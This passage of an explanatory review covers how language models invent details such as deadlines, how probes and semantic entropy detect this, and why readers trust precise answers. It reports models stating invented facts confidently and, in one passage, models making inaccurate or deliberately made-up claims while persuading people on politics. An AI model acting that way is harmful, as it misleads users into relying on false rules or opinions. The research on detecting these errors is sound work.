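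The study's most useful example of invented details came from asking the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known" features, which held back the refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model refused. Recognising the name was enough for the model to start an answer, which it completed with a title that suited a deep-learning researcher.

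Refusal may not be the default in every model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found no distinct feature for confabulation in Qwen3-1.7B. Confabulation looked like an ordinary attempt to answer with the fact missing. The model refused 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. Steering the model could make it begin almost any answer like a refusal, but only about a third of those answers were refusals. Forcing the opening words worked equally well, so steering probably changed little beyond how the answer began.

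### A well-known agency with an obscure deadline

The Karpathy example suggests how a model might treat a procedural question, though this is an inference, because the experiments used athletes, songs and papers. Suppose a user asks how long they have to contest a rarely used penalty from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The agency's name is extremely common in training text, so it should activate the "known" features and suppress the refusal. If the model never learned this deadline, it may then give a number typical of appeals, or the deadline for a better-known IRS procedure.

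The small county's housing office has an unfamiliar name, which should leave the "can't answer" features active. A user might get "I don't know" for the obscure office and an invented deadline for the famous agency. Models can recognize a name such as Tax-Free Childcare without knowing the details of the scheme, which might also help explain why they almost never abstained in the GOV.UK test.

### Probes that flag invented details

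If recall and invention look different inside a model, a probe could warn the user while the model is still writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They had several open models write long, detailed answers about law, biology, famous people and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted details with either of the last two labels as invented.

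The probe reads the activations at each token, from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. A detail's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". The model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds almost no computation. A stronger version also trains small sets of extra weights inside the model, which can slightly change what the model writes.

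The usual measure of such detectors is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen invented detail gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, as a comparison:

| Method | AUC, long answers | Inventions caught when 10% of genuine details are flagged | AUC, short trivia answers |
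|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with extra weights | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

The advantage was smaller for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, where a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token reached 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe.

Even the best of these probes would raise many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 1,000 details, of which 50 are invented. At the setting in the table, the probe would catch 36 of the inventions but also flag 95 genuine details, so nearly three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues don't consider it reliable enough for practical use. When they had a system stop and abstain as soon as the score crossed a threshold, meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

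A probe doesn't need the weights of the model that wrote an answer, because it can run on a different model while that model processes the text. Across five open models, this typically lowered the AUC by only 0.02 to 0.04. An open model might therefore be able to check a chatbot whose weights are private, though the experiment didn't include such a chatbot. Every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because their text can include true facts that a smaller model never learned, in which case a correct but obscure deadline could look invented.

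The labels also contain errors. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 details. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The labels would probably be worse for local rules, because the process would label a real time limit as invented if its search missed the only county PDF that states it. Invented deadlines can also be difficult for this method because "30 days" is a real limit at many agencies, just not at the one in question. Obeso and colleagues say that false connections between real things are a weak point of their approach, although their labels sometimes caught them.

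A follow-up, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), used probes to correct details as well as flag them. Gemma 3 12B reconsidered each claim that a probe flagged and either kept, retracted or corrected it. Other probes graded its attempts, and the grades served as training rewards. The complete system, which picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction, cut invented claims by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model inventing less on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made further inventions less likely. A company that trained a model this way and then switched the probes off would therefore lose most of the benefit.

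### What the detectors are picking up

A probe can predict errors without detecting what the model knows. For example, the model may get more questions wrong about small counties than about federal agencies, and a probe can learn to tell those questions apart. Its warnings would then be useful on average, but it would also flag a small county's deadline that the model had learned correctly.

Kazei checked for this by comparing probes with classifiers given only the question's wording, length, subject and similar clues. The probe was at most about 3 percentage points better at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 21 to 25 points on two standard trivia datasets, so its activations contained information that the question didn't. One possible reason is that Llama's post-training taught it to refuse questions it had been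 answering confidently and wrongly. The developers of the other models in the study described no such step. Obeso and colleagues' finding that probes transfer easily to other models' text raises a similar doubt, because a probe that works on another model's text can't depend entirely on what that model had learned.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to trace invention to individual neurons, the basic units of the network. They found that fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to predict wrong answers in six models. In Llama-3.3-70B, predictions of whether trivia answers were true or false were correct 83% of the time using the selected neurons, compared with 68% using randomly chosen ones. For questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name, the figures were 97% and 70%. The method failed on those questions in Llama-3.1-8B, with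 43% for the selected neurons and 51% for random ones. Amplifying the selected neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore think the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply with the user.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), a re-test, again predicted errors in two Gemma models, but its results don't support the idea that invention has a specific location. In one model, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection, so others might have predicted errors equally well. Suppressing nine of the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. The effect was small, and a cure would have raised accuracy. But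 the grading method counts refusals as wrong, so part of the drop could be the model declining to guess.

Features tied to wrong numbers would be the most useful for detecting invented deadlines and fees. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports two features linked to number substitution and others linked to swapped names. If these features also work on procedural questions, they could help distinguish an invented time limit from an invented form.

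### Errors that look like knowledge

Probes have more trouble detecting a wrong answer when the model has learned to associate that answer with the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, so the model produces the wrong answer in much the same way as it would recall a correct one. It has no such association when it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland.

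To separate these cases, the researchers stopped the model from using the subject's name at the point where it answers and measured how much its probabilities changed. A large change meant that the error depended on the name. In Llama-3-8B, the best probe distinguished correct answers from errors weakly connected to the name with an AUC of 0.93, but from errors that depended on the name with an AUC of only 0.69. Refusal training showed a similar gap. The model learned to refuse 82% of the questions that led to weakly connected errors, but only 33% of those that led to name-dependent errors, even when it was trained on that kind.

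Name-dependent errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. But another 34% of answers about the most popular subjects were errors of the more detectable kind. The 14% may be too low because the cut-off was strict. An error counted as name-dependent only if it relied on the name more than the average correct answer did.

These results suggest that a probe would have a fair chance of catching a generic "30 days" in the IRS example. It would be more likely to miss a limit misapplied from another IRS procedure. An outdated rule should be harder still to catch. Minnesota's old witness rule for absentee ballots was correct for years, so a model that learned it would be recalling it, not inventing it. Cheang and colleagues didn't test outdated facts, but nothing in their account suggests that activations would reveal a change in the law.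 Probes are therefore a possible check for invented details, but a poor one for the outdated rules that caused the clearest errors in the election tests.

### Do newer models know their limits better?

Newer models give fewer false answers, which could be because they encode more facts or because they more reliably detect when they lack one. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that most of the progress on factual questions has come from encoding more facts. They suspect that models can't fully separate their correct answers from their errors.

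Yona and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every deadline with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong deadlines. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of answers wrong and has a discrimination score (AUC) of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 deadlines, it would lose about 390 of the 750 correct ones. At an AUC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work, the loss would still be about 28%. The loss would fall below 5% only at an AUC of 0.95 or higher.

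They say no reported method comes close to 0.95 on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. This seems too strong, since Obeso and colleagues reached 0.98 on trivia. But the same probe reached only 0.90 on long answers, and their abstention experiment also lost about half of the correct answers.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, are more optimistic. They asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Their score, $d'$, compares how often a model says "yes" for questions it gets right (the hit rate) and for questions it gets wrong (the false alarm rate):

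$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A model that says "yes" equally often in both cases scores 0, and a score of 1 is moderate. The hit and false alarm rates below follow from other figures in the paper:

| Model | Correct answers | Said "yes" when right | Said "yes" when wrong | $d'$ |
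|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

All three models reported knowing the answer to most of the questions they got wrong. Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as Claude but much worse at recognising its own errors, so a more accurate model isn't necessarily better at recognising when it is wrong.

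Park and colleagues trained small open models to improve this awareness. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each copy on its answers and on whether it had predicted them correctly, and moved the model's weights towards the better copies. Qwen2.5 1.5B's score rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 43% to 42%. This is good evidence that a model can become more aware of its limits without learning more facts. The improvement carried over to other datasets and languages, and to fictional facts the researchers had taught a model beforehand.

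The two papers' results are largely compatible, although Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, cite them for contrasting views. The best score after training was 1.02. Under standard assumptions, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, well within the range where Yona and colleagues expect a heavy loss of correct answers. Training can improve how well a model detects its limits, but so far not enough for reliable abstention.

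More recent models may have moved further. Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate on the AA-Omniscience test suggests good awareness of what it knows, but it could also reflect caution that held back many correct answers. Testers could find out by making the model answer the questions it declined. If it answered few of them correctly, it had been declining the right questions. Repeating the test on successive versions of the same model would show how much of the progress comes from better awareness and how much from knowing more.

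## Why readers believe a precise detail

Someone who asks a chatbot about the housing office's appeal period sees only "You must appeal within 30 days" and has to judge it from the wording, while researchers who have the model's weights can look for signs that an answer is a guess. Psychologists have found that people often treat exactness as a sign of knowledge. This habit is reasonable between people, although exactness is a weak guide to what someone knows. No published experiment seems to have tested the habit on a deadline that a chatbot invented, so the explanation draws on studies of prices, waiting times, trivia and political arguments.

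### What listeners infer from detail

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperation under unstated rules, which he called maxims. Speakers should say only what they know to be true, be relevant and clear, and give as much information as the listener needs but no more. People often break these rules, but listeners interpret what they hear as if the speaker were trying to follow them. If a clerk at the housing office says "about three weeks", the listener assumes that the clerk doesn't know the exact limit or doesn't think it matters. If the clerk says "21 days", the listener assumes that the clerk knows it isn't 20 or 22, because a cooperative speaker with only a rough idea would have given a rough answer.

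Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, tested this with lengths of time. They asked 267 people on a university campus to imagine that a dealership had estimated how long a car repair would take, and to give the shortest and longest wait they might face. The gap between the two averaged 24.8 days when the estimate was "1 month", 20.6 days when it was "30 days" and 20.3 days when it was "31 days". In a second version, 90 students marked the earliest and latest likely completion dates of a construction project on a calendar. The dates were 140 days apart for a project expected to take "1 year", 105 days for "12 months" and 84 days for "52 weeks". (Despite the paper's title, nobody saw "365 days".)

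"30 days" narrowed people's expectations as much as "31 days" did, so counting in days seems to be enough to make a period sound exact, even when the number is round. This matters most for invented deadlines, which are likely to be round numbers.

Precision also affected what people chose. Zhang and Schwarz asked 84 people to pick one of two GPS devices for an imaginary 90-minute hike over difficult ground. They found that 26% chose the cheaper device when its battery life was listed as "up to 2 hours", compared with 57% when it was listed as "up to 120 minutes".

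The effect disappeared when people had reason to doubt the source. In another experiment, 128 people read that a new car would launch in "2 years" or "104 weeks", and estimated how long any delay might last. When the news came from the company's chief research officer, they expected a delay of 17.6 months for "2 years" but only 9.6 for "104 weeks". When it was a rumour from a fan website, the estimates were 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that could easily be chance. A similar experiment with 65 people found that more precise wording had no effect when the speaker was a power company with a history of falsifying its financial reports.

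People discount an exact figure if they think the source couldn't know it. They have little reason to think this of a chatbot, because it answers many questions about rules correctly and its wording doesn't show which answers are guesses.

### How well precision tracks knowledge

Trusting an exact answer more than a rounded one makes sense only if people who give exact answers tend to know more. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) tested this in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*. Forty people read 40 facts with four-digit answers, then answered questions about 20 of them. None of the correct answers ended in zero, but 410 of the 800 responses did, so people were rounding. They rounded less when they were more confident (an average correlation of 0.42), and their exact answers tended to be closer to the truth (0.22). These results suggest that precision is weak evidence of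 accuracy.

Seven of the 40 never rounded. Their average error was 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else. Welsh and colleagues suspect that when these people weren't sure of the last digits, they typed in meaningless ones. Seven is a very small group, but a chatbot that supplies a number whenever a sentence needs one behaves much like them. These seven people were always precise, so their precision didn't indicate how sure they were. But someone who heard only one of their answers couldn't have told it from a real memory.

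### Choosing the precise adviser

People also prefer advice from someone precise. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer. In one, volunteers read answers to geography questions and judged someone who said "20.85 miles" to be more confident than someone who said "21 miles". In the other, players guessed prices after hearing suggestions from an audience, some round, such as $60, and some not, such as $63. When players chose audience members to advise them in later rounds, they preferred the ones who had given precise estimates, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*.

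People will even give up some accuracy for a more informative answer. Zhang and Schwarz cite a 1995 study by Yaniv and Foster in which 80% of participants preferred the estimate "$18–20 billion" to "$20–40 billion", although the true value was $22.5 billion and only the wider range contained it. The preference is defensible because the middle of the narrow range is closer to the true value, missing it by $3.5 billion rather than $7.5 billion.

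Readers' preference for precise estimates can do harm when the estimate is a deadline. If the limit is 21 days, "25 days" is close but could lead someone to appeal too late, while the vaguer "two to four weeks" would lead a careful reader to appeal in time.

A chatbot may not need to hide its uncertainty for people to listen, according to the largest set of experiments on this question. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies in which 17,615 people received numerical advice either with or without a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. Participants had a financial incentive to be accurate. In all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to follow the advice when it came with an interval, though not every difference was statistically significant.

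These results are compatible with Yaniv and Foster's if people dislike a wide range in place of a single answer but don't mind a range around one. A chatbot could then say that 30 days is the most common limit but that some offices allow only 14, without losing credibility. The same finding also suggests that a chatbot that invented both the deadline and the range around it might be more persuasive than one that invented only the deadline.

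### Plain statements sound checked

Chatbots usually state a deadline without saying how sure they are. That might seem less convincing than "I am certain the deadline is 30 days", but Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, found that it is often more so. They ran nine studies with 2,784 people in total. In one, 301 people read short dialogues in which somebody answered a factual question, and said whether the speaker had checked the fact or guessed. The table gives the share who thought the speaker had checked:

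| Question | Plain statement | "It is certain" or "for sure" | "I am certain" or "I am sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What time is it, in the middle of the night? | 70% | 38% | 28% |
| How warm is the water? | 33% | 11% | 7% |
| How much alcohol is in this drink? | 54% | 58% | 21% |

In another study, 301 people rated whether they would accept a statement as fact or want it checked. They leaned towards accepting plain statements 65% of the time, but only 43% of the time when the statement included a word such as "certainly" or "definitely". For example, "Jack owns two cars" scored 3.24 out of 4 for acceptability, while "Jack surely owns two cars" scored 2.29.

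People usually trust a plain statement more than one described as certain, but there are exceptions, mostly when the certainty is impersonal. In a study by Teigen and Juanchich, about two thirds of 323 people found a climate scientist more trustworthy for saying "it is certain" that the sea would rise by 50 cm than for simply saying that it would. When a new group read "I am certain" instead, most preferred the plain statement.

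A likely reason readers believe a precise detail is that people rarely say they are certain of something they have just looked up. Teigen and Juanchich asked 25 students how they would tell someone the time. With a watch to look at, 20 would say "It is three o'clock", while without one, 19 would say "I am certain it is three o'clock". Listeners are therefore usually right to assume that a plain statement has been checked.

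A language model can write "You must appeal within 30 days" whether or not it learned the limit, so the precision doesn't show that it did. Training a chatbot to drop words like "definitely" may not help, and might even make its invented deadlines look better researched. This is an inference from how people judge each other, and nobody seems to have tested it on chatbot answers.

### Whether the habit extends to software

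Some evidence suggests that people don't treat precision from a computer the way they treat precision from a person. In *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013), 112 people online estimated what retailers pay for a DVD drive that sells for either $29.75 or $30. When the price came from a retailer, they guessed a cost $4.70 below the precise price but $8.20 below the round one. When a computer program reported the price as an average from three shops, the gaps were $8.10 and $7.60, and precision made no reliable difference. Zhang and Schwarz's explanation is that people expect a person to choose a level of detail for a reason but don't expect this of an automated procedure.

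The experiment is a poor match for chatbots, so its result doesn't show that an invented deadline gains nothing from being exact. The program displayed "Fetching price data and calculating" and then produced an average, which usually has odd cents regardless of how much anyone knows about the price. A chatbot answers the particular question in sentences and can write "about a month" when there is reason to. The experiment was also small, with about 28 people in each of its four groups.

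The paper's other main experiment suggests a different condition, that the precision has to be useful for the question. Participants learned that the basketball player LeBron James, fifth in the league for shooting accuracy, had made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots, and then guessed the figure for another player. The precise number raised the average guess for the eighth-ranked player from 41.0% to 47.3% but had no reliable effect on guesses about the player ranked 108th. A person asking about a deadline needs the exact day, so a precise date easily meets this condition.

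In contrast to the DVD experiment, the newer *When do you trust AI?* (2021) reports that people rated information from an AI more highly, and were more willing to act on it, when its numbers were precise. Its five marketing studies predate ChatGPT, but they are still the better guide to chatbots because the AI gave recommendations rather than just averaging prices. Neither paper involved a rule or deadline, so how much precision adds to the credibility of a chatbot's answer about one remains unmeasured.

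### Longer answers, links and more facts

Experiments with language models have mostly varied features of an answer other than its precision. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. The 122 who saw the model's ordinary explanation could barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same task, so it contained useful information about reliability that was missing from the explanations.

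The other 179 people saw explanations that differed in length and in how much confidence they expressed. Long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made people more confident than short ones (about 24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare answer with a statement of confidence. The extra text didn't help people spot errors, since the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers.

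Most participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues knew little about the subjects of the questions, like someone asking about an unfamiliar rule. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model would have been right in 39%. The researchers varied the length of the explanation but not its precision, so the study doesn't show whether an exact figure would have had the same effect as a longer explanation.

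Even irrelevant links can raise trust too. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no links, one link or five. Some participants got links relevant to the answer, and others got links the researchers took at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with links more, and one link raised trust as much as five. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones, but answers with random links still scored higher than answers with none.

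Participants checked links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one, just under 10%, and "checking" meant only moving the mouse over the link's number to see the web address. They put less trust in the answers they checked, but this is only a correlation, and doubt may have prompted the check. When they checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no links. A glance at the address may expose a link on the wrong subject, but it would not have raised doubts about the Air Canada chatbot's link, which led to the right page.

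Both studies looked at single answers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied whole conversations on a much larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (December 2025). They had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK, using one of eight strategies. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

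Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation on average, and 62% of them were accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That works out to nine or more inaccurate claims in a typical fact-heavy conversation, compared with about two in the others.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasiveness once they accounted for the total number of claims. An invented fact, if it persuades at all, seems to do so only by adding to the number of claims. The study concerned political opinions, whereas someone who asks for a deadline already wants to believe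 the answer. Still, it suggests that a reader could find an answer with six exact details more convincing than one with two, even if the four extra details were invented.

### What official wording adds

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Under section 14(b), you must file your appeal in writing within 30 days of the date on your decision letter." The office's real limit is 21 days, and section 14(b) doesn't exist. The sentence looks authoritative for several reasons, and the experiments above provide some evidence for most of them, but all of that evidence comes from other settings.

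The section number resembles a citation, though readers can't hover over it to see where it leads. Ding and colleagues measured the effect of links, and we can only infer that a section number has a similar effect. "You must" presents the deadline as the office's requirement instead of the chatbot's opinion. That should make the deadline more believable, since Teigen and Juanchich's participants often trusted impersonal certainty more than personal certainty, but the researchers didn't test words of obligation. The effect of the day count has the best support, since people in the car repair study took "30 days" as more exact than "1 month", although they were judging an estimate and not a legal limit.

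The correct details around an invented deadline may persuade readers as much as its precision does. Many offices do want appeals in writing, and many deadlines do run from the date on the letter. A reader who knows this can confirm part of the answer from memory and may then trust the number too.

In the closest test of such an answer, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of a single question and answer. Some saw a question about the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, while the wrong one gave 500 mg and later doses that were also far too high. The answers were otherwise identical, including the closing advice to consult a healthcare professional.

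Other participants saw a right or wrong answer about caring for a houseplant or about a physics problem. Across all three topics, people rated the correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy on average and the wrong ones 3.63. They were more sceptical of the medical answers in general. But among the four fifths of participants whose screenshot included some statement of confidence, the gap between right and wrong answers didn't differ reliably by topic, so they weren't noticeably better at spotting the fivefold error in the medical answer than the errors in the other two.

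This shows that readers have trouble recognising a wrong figure in a well-written answer. It doesn't show that the exact figure made them believe the answer, because nobody saw a version with a vague dose. To test the effect of precision, researchers could give people the same answer about an appeal with "within 30 days", "within about a month" or no period, then ask what date they would put in their calendar and whether they would check it first. Adding or removing the section number would also test the effect of the official style.

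Some readers are suspicious of confident answers, but deadlines may not trigger that suspicion. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who score well on a test of reflective thinking tend to see a highly confident forecaster as incompetent, unless the context suggests that the outcome really is close to certain. An exact forecast of next year's house prices sounds foolish, but a filing deadline has an exact, written answer, so even a careful reader could see a precise reply as normal.

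### Warnings and confidence labels

If the wording doesn't show that an answer is a guess, a chatbot could add a warning. Warren and colleagues tested five kinds of indicator in the same experiment: a label giving high or low confidence, the same information in a more prominent speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, and source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. A sixth group saw no indicator.

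The effects were small. On average, people rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when they saw a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 when they saw a low-confidence one. No type of indicator clearly changed perceived accuracy compared with the others or with none. High- and low-confidence indicators appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment measured how strongly people react to a warning, not how much an accurate warning would help them.

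Steyvers and colleagues found a much stronger reaction. People's confidence in an answer dropped substantially when its explanation began "I am not sure", while "I am somewhat sure" had an intermediate effect. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate.

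The results may differ because of the number of answers each person saw. Whether the doubt appeared in a sentence in the answer or a label below it seems unlikely to explain the difference, because one of Warren and colleagues' indicators also put the doubt into words and did no better at changing perceived accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues' participants judged 40 answers each, with varying levels of confidence, so they could compare an unsure answer with a sure one. Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that an adviser whose confidence varies between predictions can seem more expert, even if that confidence is lower on average. A chatbot that expressed doubt about some deadlines and not others might therefore be more useful and more credible than one with the same disclaimer under every answer.

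Readers also have to understand what a confidence figure means. Among eight AI users aged 16 to 29 interviewed by Warren and colleagues, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, so "I wouldn't need to do that". That last reading would be dangerous for the labetalol answer or the invented appeal period, because readers could take the confidence label as a reason not to check. The sample was too small and too narrow in age to show how common this reading is.

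People report checking chatbot answers more often than researchers have observed. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, about 95% said they verified them at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. Around four in five wanted to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or legal matters. Ding and colleagues' participants looked at the links for fewer than one answer in ten. Those participants had less at stake than someone facing a real deadline, and they might have verified answers in other ways, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

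After the ratings, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer had been right. The confidence indicators then no longer measurably affected trust. In the groups that had seen one, trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on the five-point scale if the answer was wrong. These participants learned of the error within minutes. A tenant who relies on the invented 30-day deadline and appeals on day 29 will learn of the error only when the office rejects the appeal, and one who appeals in the first week may never find out.

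## Detecting invention by questioning the model again

A tenant can't tell from one chatbot answer whether "30 days" is a rule or a guess, but asking again may help. If training firmly linked the housing office to its 21-day limit, nearly every new answer will be 21 days. Otherwise, the model picks from a range of common appeal periods and can give different ones on different attempts, just as DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. This test requires no documents or access to the model's weights, but it does require some randomness, because software that always picks the most likely token will usually repeat the same guess.

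### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a score. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, and keep every answer.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges. "You have 30 days" and "The limit is 30 days" form one group, and "60 days" starts another.
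3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers spread across them.

If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose ten answers about the appeal period come out like this:

| Answer | Times given | $p_i$ | $-p_i \ln p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 60 days | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 90 days | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
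| 14 days | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The last column adds up to a score of about 1.28 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers had been 30 days, there would be one group and the score would be 0. Ten different answers would score 2.30. An operator can choose a cut-off and have the chatbot withhold its number when the score is higher. The score doesn't identify the right answer, and the true limit of 21 days isn't among the four answers here.

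The table uses the simpler version of the method, which only counts answers. The full version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in it, but a commercial chatbot may not provide those. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

The amount of variation also depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At 0.5, it draws the more likely ones more often, so a 40% chance of "30 days" in the example would rise to 53%, even though the model has no more information about the office.

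Grouping can also go wrong. When the researchers asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The two dates don't conflict, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. With deadlines, stricter grouping is often right, because "30 days from the date on the letter" and "30 days from when you receive it" can end on different days.

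Across 30 combinations of datasets and small or medium-sized models from 2023, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for having the model judge whether its own answer was true. On the newer Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues found that semantic entropy performed similarly on short trivia answers but clearly worse on long ones.

Most of the extra computation goes into generating ten more answers per question. Grouping them takes at least 18 checks of whether one answer implies another, but a small model can do those. Software can stop asking once the answers clearly agree. Ding (2026) simulated this on stored answers in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* and needed about 20 per question instead of 50, with no increase in errors.

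### Testing each detail separately

Asking the model the same question again and comparing the whole answers works badly when they contain several facts. The earlier answer, for example, cited section 14(b) and required an appeal in writing within 30 days. A second answer might omit the section number and add the office's address. The two answers would then differ even if they agreed that the appeal must be in writing and within 30 days.

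Farquhar and colleagues therefore have a model split a long answer into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer, such as "How long does a tenant have to appeal?" The original model answers each question three times. A claim's score is the entropy of those three answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. In the example, the model might answer "in writing" every time but change the number of days, so only the number would get a warning. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

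Asking "Which rule sets the deadline?" leaves room for a different answer, whereas "What does section 14(b) say about appeals?" assumes the section exists and may prompt the model to invent something else.

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, repeats the original prompt several times instead of asking extra questions. It then compares each sentence of the first answer with all the new answers. In one version, a language model judges whether each new answer supports the sentence, and the sentence's score is the share of new answers that don't. If seven of ten new answers fail to support "within 30 days", the score is 0.7. A new answer that never mentions a deadline also counts as failing to support it, so the method can flag true details that the model doesn't always include.

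A later framework, *SelfCheck-Eval*, has a module that needs less computation because it counts words. A word in the first answer that is rare in the new answers raises the score. The module also pools words that occur in similar contexts, which could be a weakness for deadlines, because "30" and "60" appear in similar sentences.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims in a way that could miss some of the clearest inventions. It sorts 25 new answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, then calculates the entropy across those three groups. If a chatbot invents a phone number for the housing office and the 25 new answers give 25 other numbers, they all contradict the claim. They therefore fall into one group and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 had confirmed the number. Grouping the answers by whether their numbers match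 would give the highest possible entropy.

### Asking for a confidence figure

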